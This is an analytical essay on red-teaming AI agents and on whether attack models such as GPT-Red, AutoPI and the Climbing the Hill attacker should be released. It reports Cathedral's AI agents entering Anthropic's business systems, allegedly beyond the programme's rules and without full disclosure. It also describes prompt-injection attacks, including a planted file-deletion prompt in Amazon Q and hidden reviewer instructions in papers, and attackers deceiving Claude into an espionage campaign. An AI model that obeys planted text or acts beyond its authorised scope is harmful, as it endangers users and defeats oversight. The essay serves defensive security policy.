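The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral had some permission to test Anthropic, but the two companies disagreed about how far it went. Cathedral ran AI agents under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. In under 12 hours, the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, according to a draft of Cathedral's findings described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

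Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," a spokesperson said, adding that Anthropic cut off access the same day. The company also said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to outside products, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort.

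Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post. Cathedral replied that it had followed best practice for security research and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. It called the findings a wake-up call for American business, while Anthropic considered them overstated.

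Each company had a commercial interest in its own version of events. Cathedral sells security tools, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Without a full log of the agents' actions to compare with the programme's rules, outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral exceeded its permission.

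The weaknesses were real, and Anthropic closed the access routes, informed federal officials and stopped using the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post and concluded that Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. But a useful result can't authorise a test after the fact, because then any intruder who found something important would have a defence.

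The suppliers' position is also unclear. Anthropic could invite Cathedral to test its accounts, but each supplier still had to decide whether to let outsiders look for flaws in its product. A programme like this should state whether outside software is in scope, what testers must do if they find confidential data, and how soon they must stop and report. For an AI tester, it should also require a complete log of the agents' actions, because the people running them may not know everything they did.

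A test may also uncover a flaw that only a supplier can fix. Researchers usually tell the supplier privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow suppliers, but a small supplier that receives many AI-generated reports at once may struggle to meet them.

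### How independent the tester should be

A developer testing its own model, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, has the best access to the model and the strongest reason to want a good result. A deployer such as the furniture shop has less access but knows which refunds are improper, and it bears the loss if an attack works. It also has an incentive to stop testing once the agent seems ready to launch.

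A rival developer has the skill to attack a model and little reason to understate its flaws. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude models followed the instruction hierarchy well but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. Each company published unfavorable findings that the other might not have disclosed.

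But the exchange covered models in test settings, and a deployed agent's harness and permissions could change the results. Each company used tests it had developed for its own models, which may have missed weaknesses specific to the other company's models. Rivals also have reasons to exaggerate the weaknesses they find, or to understate them if they want the arrangement to continue. The different training of an outside tester's attacking model may be another advantage, though there is little evidence for this.

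Government testers don't sell competing models. In July 2025, specialists at the US government's CAISI examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that they found two new security flaws. At first, the product's protections seemed to make both flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

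This is strong evidence for having outsiders test a whole deployment, since a search limited to prompts or to code could have missed the combination. It is also modest evidence for AI assistance, because CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. But people devised the attack, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the agent contributed.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for several months on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also disabled the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in products, enforcement and training. By the end, attacking the whole system successfully required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings,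 so a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

These testers were only partly independent. OpenAI entered both partnerships voluntarily, controlled the access and wrote the public account of the results. The testers could find faults the company had missed, but they had no evident power to delay a product. Government bodies may also have national loyalties. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. The finding may well be right, but a US agency comparing Chinese and American products should expect others to want to repeat the test.

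The shop can get some independence cheaply. One of the two security staff could change the agent while the other chooses the attacks and checks the ledger. Once a year, or before giving the agent a new power such as larger refunds, the shop could pay an outsider to attack the test copy and report directly to the owner.

### Legal duties and guidance

As of December 2026, the clearest legal duty in the European Union falls on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate any model that poses "systemic risk", and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce that risk. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

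The Act does not specify whether people or models write the attacks. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for qualified outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for such evaluators and found none.

These rules cover the model and its large-scale risks, so a developer could comply while the furniture shop's agent still paid refunds to strangers. A shop that only rents a model has no duty under Article 55 to red-team it. But data protection law still makes the shop responsible for customers' personal data, which gives it a separate reason to test whether the agent can leak an address.

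More practical advice comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, released in October 2026, covers agents as well as models and applications. Its method has eight phases:

1. planning
2. reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target
3. mapping the places where an attacker could get in
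4. exploitation
5. persistence, or whether an attacker could keep their access
6. assessing the impact
7. reporting
8. remediation

The manual has no legal force, but it emphasises ethical testing and findings that others can reproduce. Attacking models mainly speed up the middle phases. The shop's staff would still have to do most of the planning, including getting permission from the two model providers, and make sure somebody acts on the report.

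## Whether attack models and tools should be released

OWASP's manual explains how to organise a test, but the furniture shop's staff still need a program to write the attacks. Several are free to download, so a thief can get them too. OpenAI said it kept GPT-Red inside the company to prevent that kind of misuse.

### Dual use and the kinds of release

Almost everything in security research is dual use, even a list of common passwords, so that alone is not a reason to publish or withhold something. The effect of a release depends on how much it adds to what attackers and defenders could already do, and on how many of each use it.

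Whether releasing an attack tool does harm or good can depend on how many defenders use it. Suppose 1,000 shops run agents with the same weakness, and thieves currently exploit it at 50 of them. Somebody then publishes a tool that finds the weakness. If 200 shops use the tool and repair their agents, and thieves use it to rob 10% of the other 800, the number of robbed shops rises from 50 to 80. If 600 shops use it and repair their agents, and thieves rob 10% of the other 400, the number falls from 50 to 40.

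A publisher can also choose what to release, and can't take most of it back.

| What the publisher releases | What an attacker gets | Can the publisher withdraw it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding | Knowledge that a weakness exists | No | OpenAI's account of the vending-machine test |
| A paper | The general method, sometimes with sample attacks | No | Wallace and colleagues on GPT-Red |
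| A collection of working attacks | Text to copy and send | No, but it works less well as models improve | The attacks that AutoPI generated |
| Code | A search program, which still needs a model to write the attacks | No | PyRIT, garak, Promptfoo, PIMiner |
| A hosted service | Results or limited use, with the provider watching | Yes | Gray Swan's tests with its attacker, Shade |
| A trained attacker's weights | An attacker that runs offline and can learn more | No | The attacker from *Climbing the Hill* |

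OpenAI released findings and a paper on GPT-Red. The paper outlines the training and prints some of GPT-Red's attacks, including eight that the researchers picked at random. In the examples, an older OpenAI model follows the planted text, while GPT-5.6 ignores it. A reader can therefore copy a few attacks that worked on models some businesses may still use, but can't use GPT-Red to write new ones.

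Damianakis and Psounis released far more of AutoPI, including the program, its prompts and every attack it generated. AutoPI runs on an ordinary open model, so they had no trained attack model to withhold. They published the attacks so that others could rescore them, since a company can change or retire a hosted target at any time.

Some researchers who train attackers have also released their code or models. Wen and colleagues put the code for RL-Hammer in a public Meta repository, and the code for the attacker in *Learning to Inject* (2026) is also public. *Climbing the Hill* went furthest by releasing a trained attacker, which Damianakis and Psounis could download and run.

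The general-purpose testing tools are also open. Microsoft's PyRIT is a library of parts for building attacks, from simple rewording to long conversations involving several models, and Microsoft's red team has used it in more than 100 exercises. NVIDIA's garak runs a large set of ready-made probes. Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, covers more than 50 types of vulnerability and can repeat its tests automatically whenever a developer changes the software, according to Prompt Injection Report, a guide to security tools. OpenAI lets anyone download Promptfoo but withholds GPT-Red, which makes sense if Promptfoo adds little to what attackers can already do and GPT-Red would add a lot.

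### The case for keeping an attacker private

When OpenAI announced the work of Wallace and colleagues, it cited a fear of misuse. That fear justifies keeping GPT-Red secret only if four things are true. GPT-Red must add to what attackers can do. Attackers must be unable to build something similar soon. Secrecy must keep GPT-Red from them. Defenders outside OpenAI must lose less from the secrecy than attackers would gain from a release.

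GPT-Red would very likely make attackers more effective against well-defended agents. It kept finding ways to steal data from OpenAI's coding agent after an ordinary GPT-5.5 had stalled. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that more than 90% of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on an older GPT-5 model, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. Even a one-in-five success rate would be serious for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' emails.

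Attackers have less need of a released attack model against weaker targets, because other models will help them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test in which the AI company Scale sent six models 1,849 human-written requests for hacking help. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, responded 44% of the time with an answer that was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. Every closed model from a leading developer did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two did so less than 1% of the time.

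Scale sells red-teaming, and its test wasn't about prompt injection. A model also judged the answers by reading them, so some of the 44% may not have worked. But the result weakens the idea that attackers need a specially trained model to get an AI's help. It may be easier to get help with writing an injection than with hacking, since the request can look like one for an ordinary email.

Prompt injections found in real use have often been crude. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. The same month, an intruder added a prompt to an official release of Amazon's Q coding extension, telling the assistant to delete the user's files. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped it from running. Neither attack needed anything like GPT-Red. However, crude attacks are the easiest to notice, so the known cases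 probably understate attackers' skill.

Keeping attack models and tools secret therefore helps most when an agent already resists ordinary attacks. It does little for the furniture shop if a thief can get a refund with a message that any downloadable model would write.

Whether attackers could soon build their own GPT-Red depends on how close a copy they need. The Next Web quotes OpenAI researcher Chris Choquette-Choo as saying that building one is "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do." A government or a rival AI company could pay for training on GPT-Red's scale, but very few criminal groups could.

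A partial substitute appeared just two months later, in September 2026, when five researchers at Pennsylvania State and Purdue universities published *Climbing the Hill*. They trained an attacker with only four billion parameters against a series of increasingly difficult targets. On AgentDyn, the benchmark that includes a simulated shop, it succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. Two earlier training methods, applied directly to the same models, never succeeded.

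Damianakis and Psounis timed one stage of that training on their own computers and estimate that all three stages would take about 78 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) if the targets ran on the same hardware. The actual cost was higher because the university team had to pay OpenAI for access to the targets, and three stages take about 90,000 queries. A small research group or a criminal with moderate funds could still afford it.

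The substitute has limits. The team didn't report attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described as its most robust model, and more than 99% of the substitute's successful attacks on an open Qwen model relied on a claim of authority. A filter or targeted training might stop many of these, while GPT-Red would be more likely to switch to another kind of attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure the gap between the two attackers, because only OpenAI can run GPT-Red.

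Attackers can also work without training a model. AutoPI's full run on AgentDojo covered 946 scenarios and took about 96 GPU-hours, or about 20 cents a scenario if a GPU rents for $2 an hour. Wang and colleagues have also released the code for PIMiner. But cheap search is much less effective on the strongest targets. AutoPI rarely succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, so an attacker targeting such a model would still have good reason to want GPT-Red.

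Criminal use of PIMiner could be easier to stop than criminal use of AutoPI. If Claude Opus 4.7 writes PIMiner's attacks, as in the published tests, Anthropic could notice them and close the account. AutoPI's attacking model ran on the researchers' own computers, with no provider monitoring it. The model's training did limit the attacks slightly. In one benchmark, 24% of AutoPI's first-round attempts produced no usable text because the model declined some of the goals.

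OpenAI can probably keep GPT-Red's weights secret for now, because it doesn't ship the model to customers and a thief would have to break into the company or bribe someone there. The ideas are much harder to keep secret. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group found the trick of imitating a model's own reasoning at around the same time as GPT-Red. Two of the researchers who made RL-Hammer public, Yuxin Wen and Chuan Guo, later worked on GPT-Red, and people who leave OpenAI can likewise take what they know with them.

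OpenAI withholds GPT-Red, but anyone who builds an agent on GPT-5.6 still benefits from it, because GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks GPT-Red wrote. That training doesn't help agents built on other companies' models, and a more resistant model can't fix a refund tool that fails to check whether an order exists. Andon Labs learned of weaknesses in its vending-machine agent because OpenAI tested the agent with GPT-Red, but other companies with agents in daily use can't order the same test.

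### What outside defenders need

Small businesses have the simplest case for access to attack tools. A shop's staff know which refunds are improper, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic will check the shop's harness for them. They need a program that can send a few hundred tricky emails to a test copy of the shop's agent, and the open tools can already do that. If Microsoft and NVIDIA withdrew their tools, the shop would lose updates and support, while thieves could keep using old copies.

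GPT-Red's weights would be much less useful to the shop. A model built from GPT-5.5 almost certainly needs expensive hardware, which two staff protecting a furniture business wouldn't buy. An organised gang might rent it for a week, so releasing the weights could help well-funded attackers more than the small defenders people often cite when arguing for openness.

Outsiders also need strong attack models and tools to check what developers and researchers say about their defences. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, but several of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind and had far more resources than a typical university group. Without public tools, almost no one except the companies that sell the models could test them properly.

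*Climbing the Hill* shows what a small group can check with a good attacker. One of its targets was a Qwen model trained with SecOPD, a defence against adaptive attacks. A standard fixed attack succeeded 3.6% of the time. The university's attacker, which had not been trained against that model, succeeded in 49.0% of single attempts and in 87.1% of scenarios within ten attempts. A business that relied on the fixed-attack figure would have greatly underestimated its risk.

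The same team tested Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection than version 1.2. An attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded within ten attempts in 82.3% of scenarios on the old version and 73.9% on the new one. The success rate of another attacker, which hadn't trained on either version, fell from 35.5% to 22.0%. Meta's description seems right, but a customer might have expected a much bigger improvement. Outside tests are useful for measuring improvements as well as for catching false claims.

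Withheld tools make such comparisons harder. Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red, Google's ASPIRE, AgentVigil or the search program that Nasr and colleagues used, so AutoPI's results don't show how it compares with any of them. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this problem by writing their own fuzzer based on AgentVigil. People can sometimes rebuild a simple tool from a published description, which weakens the security argument for withholding the code, but they can't be sure that the copy performs as well as the original.

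These arguments support releasing code and enough data to repeat a test, but they give weaker support for releasing the strongest possible attacker. An independent laboratory could check OpenAI's 84% figure by running GPT-Red under supervision on OpenAI's computers, so nobody outside OpenAI would need a copy of the weights.

### SATAN, Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Security professionals have argued about the same question for decades. In April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computer networks for known weaknesses. Critics feared that it would let unskilled people break into systems. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory distributed a program that detected SATAN's scans, and the predicted wave of break-ins didn't happen.

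Many owners didn't use SATAN to protect themselves either. In late 1996, Farmer scanned about 1,700 prominent websites, including those of banks and newspapers, and found potentially serious weaknesses in nearly two-thirds, even though SATAN had been available for free for more than a year and a half. Defenders may likewise fail to test their agents even when an attack model is available. In the example of the 1,000 shops, 200 owners might run the tool rather than 600.

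Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, is closer to an attack model because it carries out attacks as well as looking for weaknesses. Testers value it because a working attack is harder for a manager to dismiss than a weakness listed in a report. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and kept the main version open source.

Cobalt Strike's makers took the more cautious route of selling it to professional testers and vetting the buyers, but criminals have circulated cracked copies for years. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future counted more than 10,000 servers that controlled malicious software or attack tools. Cobalt Strike ran on 1,441 of them and Metasploit on 1,122. Some of these servers may have belonged to legitimate testers, and Cobalt Strike may simply be the better product for a criminal. Even so, vetting buyers didn't keep misuse of Cobalt Strike below that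 of Metasploit, which is free.

Later efforts against the cracked copies had more success. In June 2024 police in several countries, working with private companies, identified 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of Cobalt Strike, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. Fortra, which now owns the product, reported in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years. Misuse of a leaked tool can therefore fall, but only after a lot of work by people who didn't cause the leak.

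The analogy between Metasploit and tools for attacking models fails in an important way, because a model's weakness may have no complete fix. Many Metasploit attacks exploit a flaw in a particular version of a program, and an owner who installs the right update is safe from them. Publishing such an attack puts pressure on owners to install the update. A model that obeys a false claim of authority has no faulty line of code to replace. Its developer can train it on examples of the attack, but a reworded version may still work.

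A trained attacker can also be retrained as its targets change. Extra training against Muse Spark 1.2 more than doubled the success rate of the university team's attacker, and much of the gain carried over to version 1.3. Criminals who download such an attacker could retrain it whenever a new model comes out, whereas a Metasploit attack loses most of its value once owners patch their systems.

In one respect, hosted models are easier to protect than the networks of 1995. When OpenAI or Google improves a hosted model or adds a filter, every customer gets the change without installing anything. The banks Farmer surveyed had to repair their own machines one at a time, and many never did. Downloadable models lack this advantage because their developers can't update the copies already in use.

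The precedents support keeping simple tools open, because defenders came to depend on Metasploit and restricting Cobalt Strike didn't stop criminals from getting it. The precedents are less informative about GPT-Red, because none of the three earlier tools could generate a new attack for an unfamiliar target.

### Delay, redaction, vetted access and notice

Delaying release is a long-standing compromise between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and Willison notes that the fix was in place by the time the details became public that June. Five months is a long time for customers to be at risk without knowing it. But Microsoft was able to fix its own product, so people who read the details afterwards couldn't use the flaw against an up-to-date copy.

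Delay works less well if nobody knows what would make the release safe. AI developers already postpone whole models over security. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about a month after pausing it for triggering safety protocols, while still warning about its hacking ability. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company pulled another release later in September, which was likely to delay GPT-6.1. A pause gives people time to add safeguards, but the end of the pause doesn't show that they have added enough.

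For an attacking model, a better rule would be to release it only once current models resist its attacks. OpenAI seems to have done something like this with the sample attacks in its paper, where GPT-5.6 ignores the planted text. By that rule, GPT-Red isn't ready for release, because some of its strongest attacks still work on GPT-5.6. Even a tool that is harmless against the newest models could still do a lot of damage, because businesses often keep using an old model for months after a better one appears.

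Redaction means publishing the results without the parts an attacker could copy. A paper might give the success rate for each technique but not the text of the attacks. Readers then can't check the judge, which matters because judges make many mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues found a reasonable compromise for the late-2025 contest. They published the scenarios along with 95 attacks that worked on an open Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Each developer got the attacks on its own models, and the British and American government testers got everything.

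This arrangement gave the most dangerous material to the people best placed to act on it. Anyone can repeat the contest with the published scenarios, as Damianakis and Psounis did with AutoPI. But the furniture shop, which is neither a developer nor a government institute, got 95 attacks that are known not to work on the leading closed models. If its agent runs on one of those models, the shop can learn almost nothing from them.

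Vetted access could help if the provider keeps the attack model on its own computers. Cobalt Strike's makers vetted their buyers but handed over software that criminals could copy. With a hosted GPT-Red, the shop would connect its test copy, OpenAI would run the attacks, and the shop would get a report. OpenAI could keep a log, limit the number of tests and cut off anyone who misused the service. It would also earn money from a model that otherwise brings in none directly.

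The provider of a hosted attack model would need proof of the customer's identity and proof that the customer controls the target, because checking the customer's story wouldn't be enough. Oathout and colleagues describe an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. According to Anthropic, the attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out defensive tests.

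Even requiring proof of control wouldn't prevent all misuse, because a thief could build an agent much like the shop's, prove that they control it, and then use the resulting attacks on the shop. The provider could reduce this risk by describing each weakness and withholding the exact text of the attack, but then the shop couldn't resend the attack to check whether its repair had worked. A sensible compromise would be to let customers rerun successful attacks through the service without seeing them. That would annoy some honest testers, but it would still be much better for the shop than no access. For a model as expensive and capable as GPT-Red, this looks like the best available option.

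Publishers should notify affected developers before releasing any new working attack, whichever of these routes they take. OpenAI disclosed the vending-machine flaws before its safeguards were ready. The ethics statement in *Climbing the Hill* explains that the tests took place in simulations, used no real people's data and complied with the terms for the models' public interfaces, but it doesn't mention telling the developers what the team had found. The attacker, which had trained on OpenAI's models, worked on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so warning only OpenAI would have left out most of the affected companies.

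A warning about a model also has to include more detail than one about ordinary software. A programmer who learns which line of code is faulty can often repair it, but a model developer needs many of the successful attacks, along with the settings in which they worked and their success rates, to train against them and tell whether the training helped. Researchers lose very little by sending this privately. Deadlines such as Anthropic's 30 days for serious flaws are harder to apply to models, because a developer may make real progress in that time but still be unable to say that the problem is fixed.

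The people who run agents also need to hear about new attacks. If the shop's supplier spends a month retraining its model against one, the support agent will keep reading strangers' emails during that month. The supplier could tell its customers which kind of action is at risk without revealing how the attack works. The shop might then have two staff approve every refund by hand for a few weeks, which it would probably prefer to discovering the losses later in its accounts.
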